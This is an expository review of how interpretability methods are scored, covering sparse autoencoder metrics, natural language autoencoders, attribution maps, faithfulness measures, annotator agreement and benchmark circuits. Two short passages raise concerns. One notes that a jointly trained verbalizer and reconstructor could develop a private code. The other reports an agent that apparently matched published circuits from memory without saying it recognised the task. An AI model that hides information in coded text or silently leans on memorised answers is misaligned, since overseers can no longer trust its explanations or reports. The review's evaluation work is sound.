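Explained variance also depends on whether variation is measured from zero or from the mean. Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research tested K-means clustering as a crude alternative to sparse autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The method sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. Heimersheim first measured variation from zero, and 4,096 clusters appeared to explain 80% of the variance in one layer. Subtracting the mean lowered the figure to 72%, although the reconstructions had not changed.

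Researchers also average explained variance in different ways. Suppose the squared errors at two positions are 10 and 2, and the squared distances from the mean are 100 and 4. The formula above divides the totals and gives 1 − 12/104 = 0.88. A second version calculates the explained share at each position, here 0.90 and 0.50, and averages them to get 0.70. This gives activations near the mean more weight than the first version does. Heimersheim found the second version in the software for *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. A third version calculates explained variance separately for each dimension of the activations and then averages the results.

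In Heimersheim's comparison, the first two versions were roughly proportional across autoencoders trained on the same layer, but their ratio differed between layers. Either version can therefore be used to rank autoencoders for one layer, but readers need to know which version each report used to compare figures across reports.

With the first definition, clustering explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M. Sparse autoencoders often exceed 90%, but an autoencoder that explains 90% where clustering explains 87% closes less than a quarter of the gap between clustering and 100%. Heimersheim does not consider the result evidence for or against sparse autoencoders, and adds that the ones in the comparison may have been weak.

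### Dmitry's Koan

The forum post *Dmitry's Koan* argues more broadly that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. Its main example is a crude baseline, the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. If the zero point is an untrained network, sequences of up to three or four words "explain" almost all of the loss of an 80-billion-weight Llama model. With an untrained loss of 11, the invented n-gram model in the table above would score (11 − 4)/(11 − 3) = 0.88.

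Nobody would accept word counts as an explanation of Llama. The n-gram model predicts text worse than GPT-1 or even a much smaller transformer, which means much of a modern model's capability comes from the last part of the reduction in loss. A reconstruction can therefore have a loss recovered of 0.98 and still fail seriously. If a network half the size also had a loss of 3.2, the reconstruction in the example would have increased the loss as much as halving the network's size.

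The post also rejects the opposite extreme of demanding an explanation for everything. Training data are noisy and limited, training involves random choices, and networks only approximate the functions they learn. A network may also memorise a quotation that appears a few dozen times online. This improves its predictions slightly, but a useful interpretation does not have to describe every such quotation.

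The proposed solution is to find a weaker version of the network with a chosen loss, such as an earlier training checkpoint, and test the interpretation on that version. Heimersheim likes expressing losses in terms of model size or computation, but questions why researchers need the weaker network when they are trying to interpret the original one. The comparison with model size is useful even without testing the interpretation on a weaker network.

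### The unexplained remainder

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 on both measures, so researchers usually take 1 as the ceiling. That ceiling is too high if some of the variance does not matter to the network, because a complete account of what matters would then score below 1. But lowering it to the point where autoencoders stop improving could make it too low, since the remaining error may include variance that does matter.

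In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested how much of its activations a network needs. They estimated how strongly, on average over 1,000 prompts, a small change in each direction of Gemma-2-2B's activations affects the model's final layer. They called the 1,536 most influential directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet".

| | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered with the exact live part | 0.95 | 0.92 |
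| Loss recovered by autoencoders trained on the live part | 0.93–0.94 | 0.89–0.90 |
| The same autoencoders with the exact quiet part added back | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders in the middle row have a ceiling of 0.95 or 0.92, so they are much closer to the best possible score than they appear when compared with 1. On SAEBench's classification tasks, simple probes limited to a few numbers did better with the live part than with the full activations. The quiet directions are therefore unnecessary for those tasks, but removing them still leaves 5–8% of the recoverable loss unrecovered, so they matter for predicting text.

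In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Earlier work had found that this error shrinks as autoencoders grow but seems to level off above zero, perhaps because activations contain something like random noise. A linear function fitted to predict the error from the original activations explained 15% to 72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder. Linear probes predicted the error's size even better, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

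An autoencoder's error has a linear part, which a linear function can predict, and a nonlinear part, which it cannot. In the middle layers, the linear part shrank as autoencoders grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same size for a fixed number of active features. Larger autoencoders seem to learn features that smaller ones left in the linear part. If the trend continues, they will approach a limit below 1, but that limit applies to this type of autoencoder, not to every possible explanation.

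Noise in the activations would also be partly predictable from those activations, so predictability alone does not prove that the error is meaningful. Engels and colleagues ran two more informative tests. First, they added each part of the error separately back to the reconstruction. The network's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part, so both parts matter. Second, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the linear part explained 46% of its variance, compared with 41% for the nonlinear part, and its features were about five percentage points more interpretable.

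A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Features from earlier components predicted 6–10% of the total error. Existing tools can therefore explain some of this error, but not yet most of it.

### Scoring descriptions of features

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring for neurons in 2023, and researchers later applied it to sparse-autoencoder features. A model predicts activations on sample texts, guided only by a written description of the neuron or feature. For a given autoencoder, the actual activations are normally exact, so errors in the target do not limit the score. A low score could instead come from a poor description, a predicting model that misapplies a good description, or an unrepresentative sample of texts. Researchers can separate these causes by repeating one step at a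 time.

| Possible cause | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Have the describing model write several descriptions | Predicting model and texts |
| Predicting model | Run it several times, then try other models | Description and texts |
| Sampled texts | Draw new texts of the same kind | Description and predicting model |

Differences between repeated runs of the predicting model can also set a ceiling. If two runs on the same description correlate at 0.81, the highest expected correlation between one run and the exact activations is √0.81 = 0.90.

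Repeating a measurement does not reveal a mistake that the predicting model makes every time. To find one, a researcher could invent a feature with an exact rule, such as "1 on every word after a comma and 0 elsewhere", and give the model that rule as the description. Any prediction errors would then come from the model. Similarly, if every sample contains only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, redrawing the sample will not show whether the description fits weaker activations.

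*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, in which a language model writes new texts from each description and the researchers check whether the texts activate the feature. The same model wrote the texts for every method, so the test isolates the effect of the descriptions. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the success rate was 21% with the default descriptions from Neuronpedia (a public database of features), 39% with GPT-5's descriptions, and 46% with descriptions from He and colleagues' own model. Flaws in the default descriptions therefore accounted for at least 25 percentage points of the original shortfall. He and colleagues' model had an advantage, because they trained it to write descriptions that do well on this kind of test.

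Their examples also show that a sample of texts can miss those that activate a feature most strongly. For a feature related to the Dart programming language, the highest recorded activation was 80.6, but a text written from the new description produced 135.5.

Many recent studies use detection scoring, in which the predicting model only has to decide whether a feature is active in a text. Noroozi and colleagues asked a model to distinguish eight texts that activate a feature from eight that strongly activate other features, so guessing would score 0.5. They acknowledge that a test against ordinary text might give different results. A detection score of 0.7 is not comparable to a simulation score of 0.7, because simulation scores are correlations and guessing would score about 0.

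### Features from different training seeds

An accurate description of a feature applies to the autoencoder that learned it, but another autoencoder may not learn the same feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights.

An autoencoder feature has two sets of weights, one that detects it and one that adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once using each set of weights, to make the paired weights as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 features, and larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.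 Among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also pair the features, but report the average similarity of the pairs:

consistency = (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the reconstruction weights of the i-th pair and n is the number of pairs. The average was about 0.80 for autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M. An average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features are shared, so this figure does not contradict the earlier 42%. Song and colleagues also used smaller autoencoders on a different part of the network, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

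Common features were more consistent than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. Features with similar weights also tended to have similar meanings. A language model compared descriptions of paired features on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar weights and 1.7 for those with the least similar.

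The two papers disagree about which autoencoder designs are most consistent. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features at each position, while an older design penalises total activation. Paulo and Belrose found the older design more consistent, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, partly because their older-style autoencoder had many rarely active features that matched poorly.

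To estimate how often each feature reappears, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights, and compared each feature in one autoencoder with those in the other 95. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The older design had almost no features that reappeared so rarely, but it explained less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

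Removing the features that reappeared lowered the explained variance and raised the network's loss much more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones. The unstable features more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%, so unfinished training does not fully explain them.

A real feature can fail to reappear when an autoencoder is retrained. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched one another across runs at only 0.77, because each autoencoder used its spare capacity differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found another cause, which is that the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region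 differently. When they placed 20 artificial features in a single plane, the autoencoders found the plane, but individual features reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

An unstable feature can still support a claim about the region around it, but a claim about a network's individual features needs evidence from several seeds. One extra autoencoder shows only whether a feature reappeared once, while 95 are enough to estimate its reappearance rate with a standard error of at most about 0.05.

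A good description score does not show that a feature will reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for country names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.87 for detection, but the closest feature in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still got high detection scores, but very few reappeared across seeds.

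### Turning activations directly into text

Natural language autoencoders explain activations in text instead of using a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model. The *verbalizer* receives the activations from one position and writes a short text about them. The *reconstructor* tries to recover the activations from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain information about them.

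The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and the reconstructions then typically explain 30–40% of the variance. Next, they reward the verbalizer for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions and train the reconstructor on those texts, which raises the figure to 60–80%. A score of zero means doing no better than predicting the mean activation, as in the standard formula for sparse autoencoders. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation vector to the same length, so the figure covers only variation in direction and is not directly comparable with scores for raw activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that such an autoencoder loses little explained variance when applied to lightly retrained versions of the same model.

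Some of the missing variance comes from the verbalizer's random choice of words. For given activations, the average squared error is

E‖h − ĥ‖² = ‖h − m‖² + v

where m is the average reconstruction over all the texts the verbalizer might write, and v is the average squared distance of individual reconstructions from m. Two independently sampled texts give reconstructions that differ by 2v on average, in squared distance. A researcher can therefore estimate v by halving the squared distance between them, and what remains is the error that averaging more texts would not remove.

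The greater difficulty is that a false text can still lead to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer sometimes invents details, such as a particular king when the original text mentions only a dynasty. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the extent of this problem by training one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's normal summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false.

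| First trained on | Explained variance | Claims that Claude judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Normal summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two had similar reconstruction scores, probably in part because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. A third autoencoder, trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67. With that score as the floor, the rest of the explanation accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.70.

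The experiment used one fairly small model and limited training data. The explanations from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were more truthful, although the autoencoder explained less of the variance (0.61). In those explanations, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were judged plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that a text can identify a set of activations without explaining them.

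The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, because they train together. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore compares the usual reconstructor with one trained independently. It first corrects the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original for chance:

corrected score = (cosine similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

With a floor of 0.6, a similarity of 0.9 gives a corrected score of 0.75. If the independent reconstructor reached a similarity of only 0.7, its corrected score would be 0.25, and the gap of 0.50 would suggest that much of the first score depended on conventions the pair had learned together. This comparison does not show which claims in an explanation are true, so the paper also checks each claim separately.

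*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports more encouraging results on facts that the original text does not state, such as a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify these facts from either the text or the verbalizer's explanations of four to eight sets of activations from that text. The model was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Although the explanations contained false details, they made information in the activations easier to use, which a reconstruction score alone would not have shown.

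## Choosing what an explanation is compared with

Ceilings and floors both depend on the reference target, so changing the target changes both and can also change which explanation looks best. When nobody knows how a network reaches its answers, researchers commonly compare an explanation with one of four substitute targets.

| Reference target | What a high score supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
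| The network's response to interventions | The explanation predicts the effects of these particular changes | Other changes may give other answers |
| Human annotations | The explanation picks out what people consider relevant | The network may rely on something else |
| Networks built with a known mechanism | The method can recover mechanisms of this kind | Ordinarily trained networks may work differently |
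| Published expert explanations | The explanation matches what experts concluded | The experts may be wrong, or a language model may have memorised their answer |

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the network arrived at its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will believe the program reasoned that way.

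Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on people's opinions of an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. The tests should not rely on correct answers supplied by people either, because a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the faulty reasoning behind it.

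An explanation that helps people make better decisions may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the network is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the network's reasoning.

Researchers cannot observe a network's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the network will be wrong for some inputs.

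### Heart scans scored against two targets

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound video of the heart. Doctors use it to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle (the main pumping chamber) that leaves with each beat. Neural networks can make this estimate too, and researchers check them with attribution maps, which highlight the parts of the video that supposedly mattered most. If the highlighted region is mostly inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle, researchers usually take this as evidence that the network relies on the same region a doctor would.

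In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this inference on two networks. VideoMAE is a transformer, and R(2+1)D is a convolutional network, which builds its answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels and frames. They scored each network's maps by their overlap with the expert tracings, then measured how much each network depended on the ventricle.

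Overlap is the fraction of the highlighted region that lies inside the tracing. Researchers usually estimate its chance level from the tracing's share of the picture, which assumes that an uninformative map would be spread evenly. Real maps have structure that comes from the network's design, so Han and Kim instead measured the chance level by scoring random maps with the same procedure. It was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the picture.

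For the ablation, they replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. Blacking it out would have created a conspicuous shape to which the network might respond. They did the same to a control region of equal area and calculated

u = |EF_ablated − EF_original| − |EF_control − EF_original|

where EF is the predicted ejection fraction. If u is positive, the prediction depends more on the ventricle than on the control region.

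| Network and patients | Overlap, as a multiple of chance | Effect of replacing the ventricle, as a multiple of the control | Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region matters | How well overlap identifies dependent cases (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, adults | 3.55 | 2.0 | 62% | 0.52 |
| R(2+1)D, adults | 4.20 | 6.0 | 13% | 0.67 |
| R(2+1)D, children | 4.71 | 3.4 | 17% | 0.70 |

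For adults, the two networks differ by 18% in overlap but by a factor of three in the ablation ratio. The two ratios have different scales, because overlap cannot exceed 1, so it can be at most 6.1 times a chance level of 0.164, whereas the ablation ratio has no upper limit. The results for children are harder to explain by a difference of scale, because R(2+1)D has more overlap on children than on adults but depends less on the ventricle. The two targets therefore give opposite rankings of the same network's results.

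The last column gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with high dependence on the ventricle has more overlap than a randomly chosen case with lower dependence. Guessing would give 0.5. VideoMAE's AUC is close to that, so its overlap is almost no help in identifying which predictions depend on the ventricle. Even in the cases where neither region mattered, its overlap was 3.39 times chance.

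Han and Kim replaced the highlighted region outside the tracing to check whether the tracings were incomplete and the maps had correctly found something else. In adults, the network relied on that region but not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of VideoMAE cases and 4.8% of R(2+1)D cases.

Noise in the ablation could also have produced a low AUC. To measure it, Han and Kim ran two independent batches of three replacements for each case, with new pixels and a new control region every time. With A and B as the two batch averages of u, the reliability is

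λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2)

The covariance estimates the signal variance, and the denominator is the total variance of the average of all six replacements. If both batches have the same variance, this ratio is equivalent to the Spearman–Brown correction. The estimates ranged from 0.90 to 0.98, so a perfect explanation could have reached a correlation of at least 0.95 (√0.90) with the measured dependence. Noise therefore cannot explain VideoMAE's AUC of 0.52.

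The conclusion depended on how much of the video Han and Kim changed. The experts had traced the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames. When Han and Kim replaced it in just those two, VideoMAE's prediction moved by 0.0173, compared with 0.0182 for the control region. Neither region mattered in 95% of cases, and if Han and Kim had stopped there, they would have concluded that the network ignores the ventricle. But replacing the ventricle in all 32 frames had twice the effect of replacing the control. Evidently, VideoMAE doesn't need the ventricle in those two frames because the other 30 still show it.

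The study used a different attribution method for each network, so some of the difference in overlap may come from the methods. Also, a network that inferred the ventricle's movement from the surrounding muscle would appear not to use the ventricle. Han and Kim recommend reporting the AUC partly because it varied only 0.7% across three training seeds, compared with 5.7% for overlap. But they retrained only VideoMAE, whose AUC stayed near 0.5, and scores at chance level would be expected to vary little.

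### Different interventions, different answers

For language models, too, the choice of intervention can matter more than the noise in measuring its effect, which the sentence-deletion experiments found to be small. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested explanations that highlight the most important 20% of a text. They kept the highlighted words and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other texts. They then calculated how much of the original prediction remained:

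retention = (score with highlighted words kept − score for an empty text) / (original score − score for an empty text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept and the other words are deleted, the score is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. If the other words are replaced instead of deleted, the score is 0.61 and retention is 0.11/0.28 = 0.39.

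The floor comes from 50 random selections of the same number of words as the explanation selects. An explanation's win rate is the share of these selections that it beats, so 50% is no better than chance. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations of Llama-3.2 had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. For Qwen, the win rate was about 77% with either. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold for positive evidence.

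Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but the pattern mostly reversed on long film reviews. This may be because deleting most of a review leaves a text very unlike those the model learned from. Some explanations did worse than random selections. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%.

Researchers can score the same intervention in different ways. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the predicted probability when only the highlighted words remain, so smaller is better. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those words are removed, so larger is better. Suppose a network gives the review "Not a bad film: superb acting" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The numbers below are invented.

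| Highlighted word | Probability with only that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without that word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, the word "superb" scores best on sufficiency because it is enough for a positive prediction, while "not" scores best on comprehensiveness because removing it weakens the prediction most. Each measure can also disagree with *infidelity*, which tests how well attribution scores predict the effects of many changes to the input.

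Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to the idea of faithfulness itself, which does not specify which comparisons matter or how to combine them. These choices have to be based on the explanation's purpose. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the method's choices but did not determine others.

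Researchers also often claim more than an intervention supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only mechanism behind the behaviour.

### Human annotations and annotator agreement

Researchers often test an explanation's plausibility by measuring how well it matches the words people mark as justifying an answer. Basu and Chakraborty compared this match with their win rates for three models, using about 400 examples per model, and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. They could have missed a true correlation smaller than about 0.14. Measurement noise is unlikely to have hidden a strong correlation, because even if both measures had a reliability of only 0.5, an observed correlation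 of 0.04 would correspond to a true one of 0.08.

Human annotations are the right target for claims about people, but an outline of an object is an imperfect guide even to what people use to recognise it. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a picture people use by showing participants a picture for a tenth of a second and asking which of two objects it had shown. When the researchers removed the background, accuracy was 0.93, but the consistency between people's performance on these pictures and on the originals was only 0.38. Masks based on the regions that had helped people most in earlier trials gave lower accuracy (0.83) but higher consistency (0.56).

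Human targets also have noise ceilings, because annotators disagree. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), four annotators marked the relevant parts of questions and texts. Their agreement was high on one dataset, moderate on two and generally low on the rest, although the comparison covered only three examples per dataset. The same explanation could score well on one dataset and badly on another simply because the annotations differ in reliability.

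A model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, so many researchers are wrong to treat inter-annotator agreement as the highest score a model could achieve (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*). Suppose a text is ambiguous and each annotator independently calls it positive 70% of the time. Two annotators will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a model that always answers "positive" will agree with either of them 70% of the time.

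Richie and colleagues simulated two annotators who labelled items positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x was a known property of each item. They trained a simple model on 1,000 labelled items, tested it on 100 more, and repeated this 100 times. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.16 on average, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

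The missing square root explains this result too. When both labels are equally common, as they were on average in this simulation, kappa roughly equals correlation, so the ceiling for a noiseless prediction is √0.16 = 0.40. The model fell slightly short of that ceiling, partly because it had to answer yes or no, whereas the best possible prediction is a probability.

Richie and colleagues then varied how consistent the annotators were, gave them different thresholds for a positive label, and hid from the model a second property that the annotators used. In some simulations, they also made the model's answers partly random. The model still beat annotator agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its advantage because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. In all eight exceptions, the model could not see the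 second property, and in seven its answers were also partly random.

A model that falls short of annotator agreement may lack information that people use. Even a model that matches it may have room to improve, and Richie and colleagues warn that researchers who stop at that point may abandon expensive annotations too soon.

Treating disagreement as noise also assumes that there is one right answer. Plank (2022) questions this assumption in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. If one doctor considers a symptom relevant and another consistently does not, the difference is noise for a claim about doctors in general but signal for a claim about either doctor.

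### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can avoid these problems by building a network whose mechanism they already know. This approach is appealing because, according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method produces a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary transformer.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that converts short programs into transformer weights. One program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the resulting network, one component marks each "x" and an attention head then averages the marks. An interpretability method is wrong if it identifies different components or gives them different roles.

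Most of the weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and each variable has its own place in the activations. Ordinary networks usually mix many features. A method could therefore do well on Tracr's networks by exploiting properties that ordinary networks usually lack.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to carry out known mechanisms. They used *interchange interventions*, which replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. They made the matching swap in the original program and trained the network to give the same output as the program.

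That alone does not guarantee the right mechanism, because components with no assigned role can still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of those components and penalise the network if its output changes. They trained their main networks until the networks passed both tests every time on separate validation data. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on short programs and one on a simplified version of a circuit found in GPT-2.

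When a network's true circuit is known, researchers can count how many of its connections a method finds and how many false ones it adds. They can also detect differences between methods that they might miss when the correct circuit is uncertain. An earlier comparison of two methods, ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, and it did not clearly show which method was better. On 16 InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

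This result is less certain to apply to ordinary networks. InterpBench's networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and they respond more like ordinary networks than Tracr's do when the components that ACDC rejects are removed. But InterpBench's networks are very small, and each does only one task. Their gradients were also unusually small, possibly because of the strict training, and this may have put Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage because it relies on gradients.

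Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on these simple networks will also fail on large language models. The small gradients weaken that argument, because they could cause a method to fail here even if it works elsewhere. The known answers may also be partly wrong. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the intended circuits also affected the output. They note that zeroing, which many researchers consider unreliable, may have caused this.

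Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested more directly whether results carry over. They gave language models the circuits from 84 InterpBench networks and asked them to run experiments and explain what each component does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct label from five possible roles for 79% of the 163 components, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the overall task for 83% of the networks. Always choosing the most common role label would have been correct 44% of the time, so Claude's score was about 63% of the way from that floor to a perfect score.

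Khan and colleagues then used the same procedure on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained language model.

| Model writing the explanations | Description quality on the built networks (0 to 1) | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 |

Gemini ranked first on the built networks but last on the Llama circuit, often because it mistook activity associated with the answer for activity that caused it. The Llama circuit tested this distinction by including components that looked important but had little effect when changed. Ten components from one circuit are too few to establish how often such reversals occur, and Khan and colleagues had to work out the reference answers for Llama themselves. The results still show that a good score on built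 networks does not guarantee good explanations of an ordinary one.

### Published expert explanations

Published circuits describe networks trained in the ordinary way, so they avoid the problem of realism. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested whether these circuits make a good reference target. They built an agent with Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes hypotheses about a component, runs experiments and revises its explanation. They applied it to published circuits for six tasks, and GPT-5 judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched.

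The agent's scores looked competitive with the human analyses, but some disagreements exposed weaknesses in the published answers. One paper had described an attention head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the published description, even though its answer was more accurate.

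An agent can also match the published answer without examining the network. One of the best-known circuits lets GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about this circuit, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. While analysing the circuit, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations usually avoided the original paper's terms. Its score was also imperfect, so an imperfect score does not rule out memorisation. For another task, Claude guessed a mechanism similar to the published one without running any experiments.

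Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on evidence by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its score fell sharply only when more than 70% of the results were scrambled. The agent clearly used the evidence to some extent, but it could have withstood lower levels of noise either by relying on memory or by recovering the pattern from the noisy data. The score with completely scrambled results is a useful floor.

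Scoring explanations by whether they match the final answer also gives no credit for good research. The agent could test its hypotheses on new prompts and made an average of 14 tool calls per component, but it scored about the same as a simpler system that wrote its explanation in one step from a fixed set of results.

Haklay and colleagues propose using the network itself as the target instead. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. They exchanged pairs of heads and calculated a silhouette score, which is higher when the heads in each proposed group are more interchangeable with one another than with heads in other groups. Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average.

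On four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to match the experts' groups better, although the strength of the relationship varied widely. The test needs no published answer, so an agent can pass by recalling one only if the published grouping is good. The test evaluates only the grouping, so it can't detect a wrong description of a group of interchangeable heads.

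## Using agreement as the standard when no answer is known

When researchers have no reference target they trust, they often use agreement as the standard, judging an explanation by whether another analyst, another method or an equally good model would lead to it too. Shen and colleagues used this standard when they compared speech attributions across training seeds, and Song and colleagues used it when they measured the consistency of autoencoder features.

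### The case for agreement

People cannot rely on a claim that only its author can reproduce. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compares explanations to audits, which are worth paying for only if a second auditor would reach the same conclusion. The comparison is legally relevant because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that some aspects of faithful and robust explanations should hold across different interpretations.

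There is also a mathematical argument, which assumes that one right answer exists. Suppose two analysts score the importance of the same components, and their scores correlate at r. If both sets of scores are equally accurate, neither can correlate with the true importances at more than

√((1 + r)/2)

Strong disagreement between two analysts proves that at least one of them is missing a lot. When r is 0, the limit is 0.71, so at least one analyst explains no more than half of the variance in the true importances. Strong agreement doesn't prove that either analyst is accurate, because two analysts can agree perfectly on scores unrelated to the truth.

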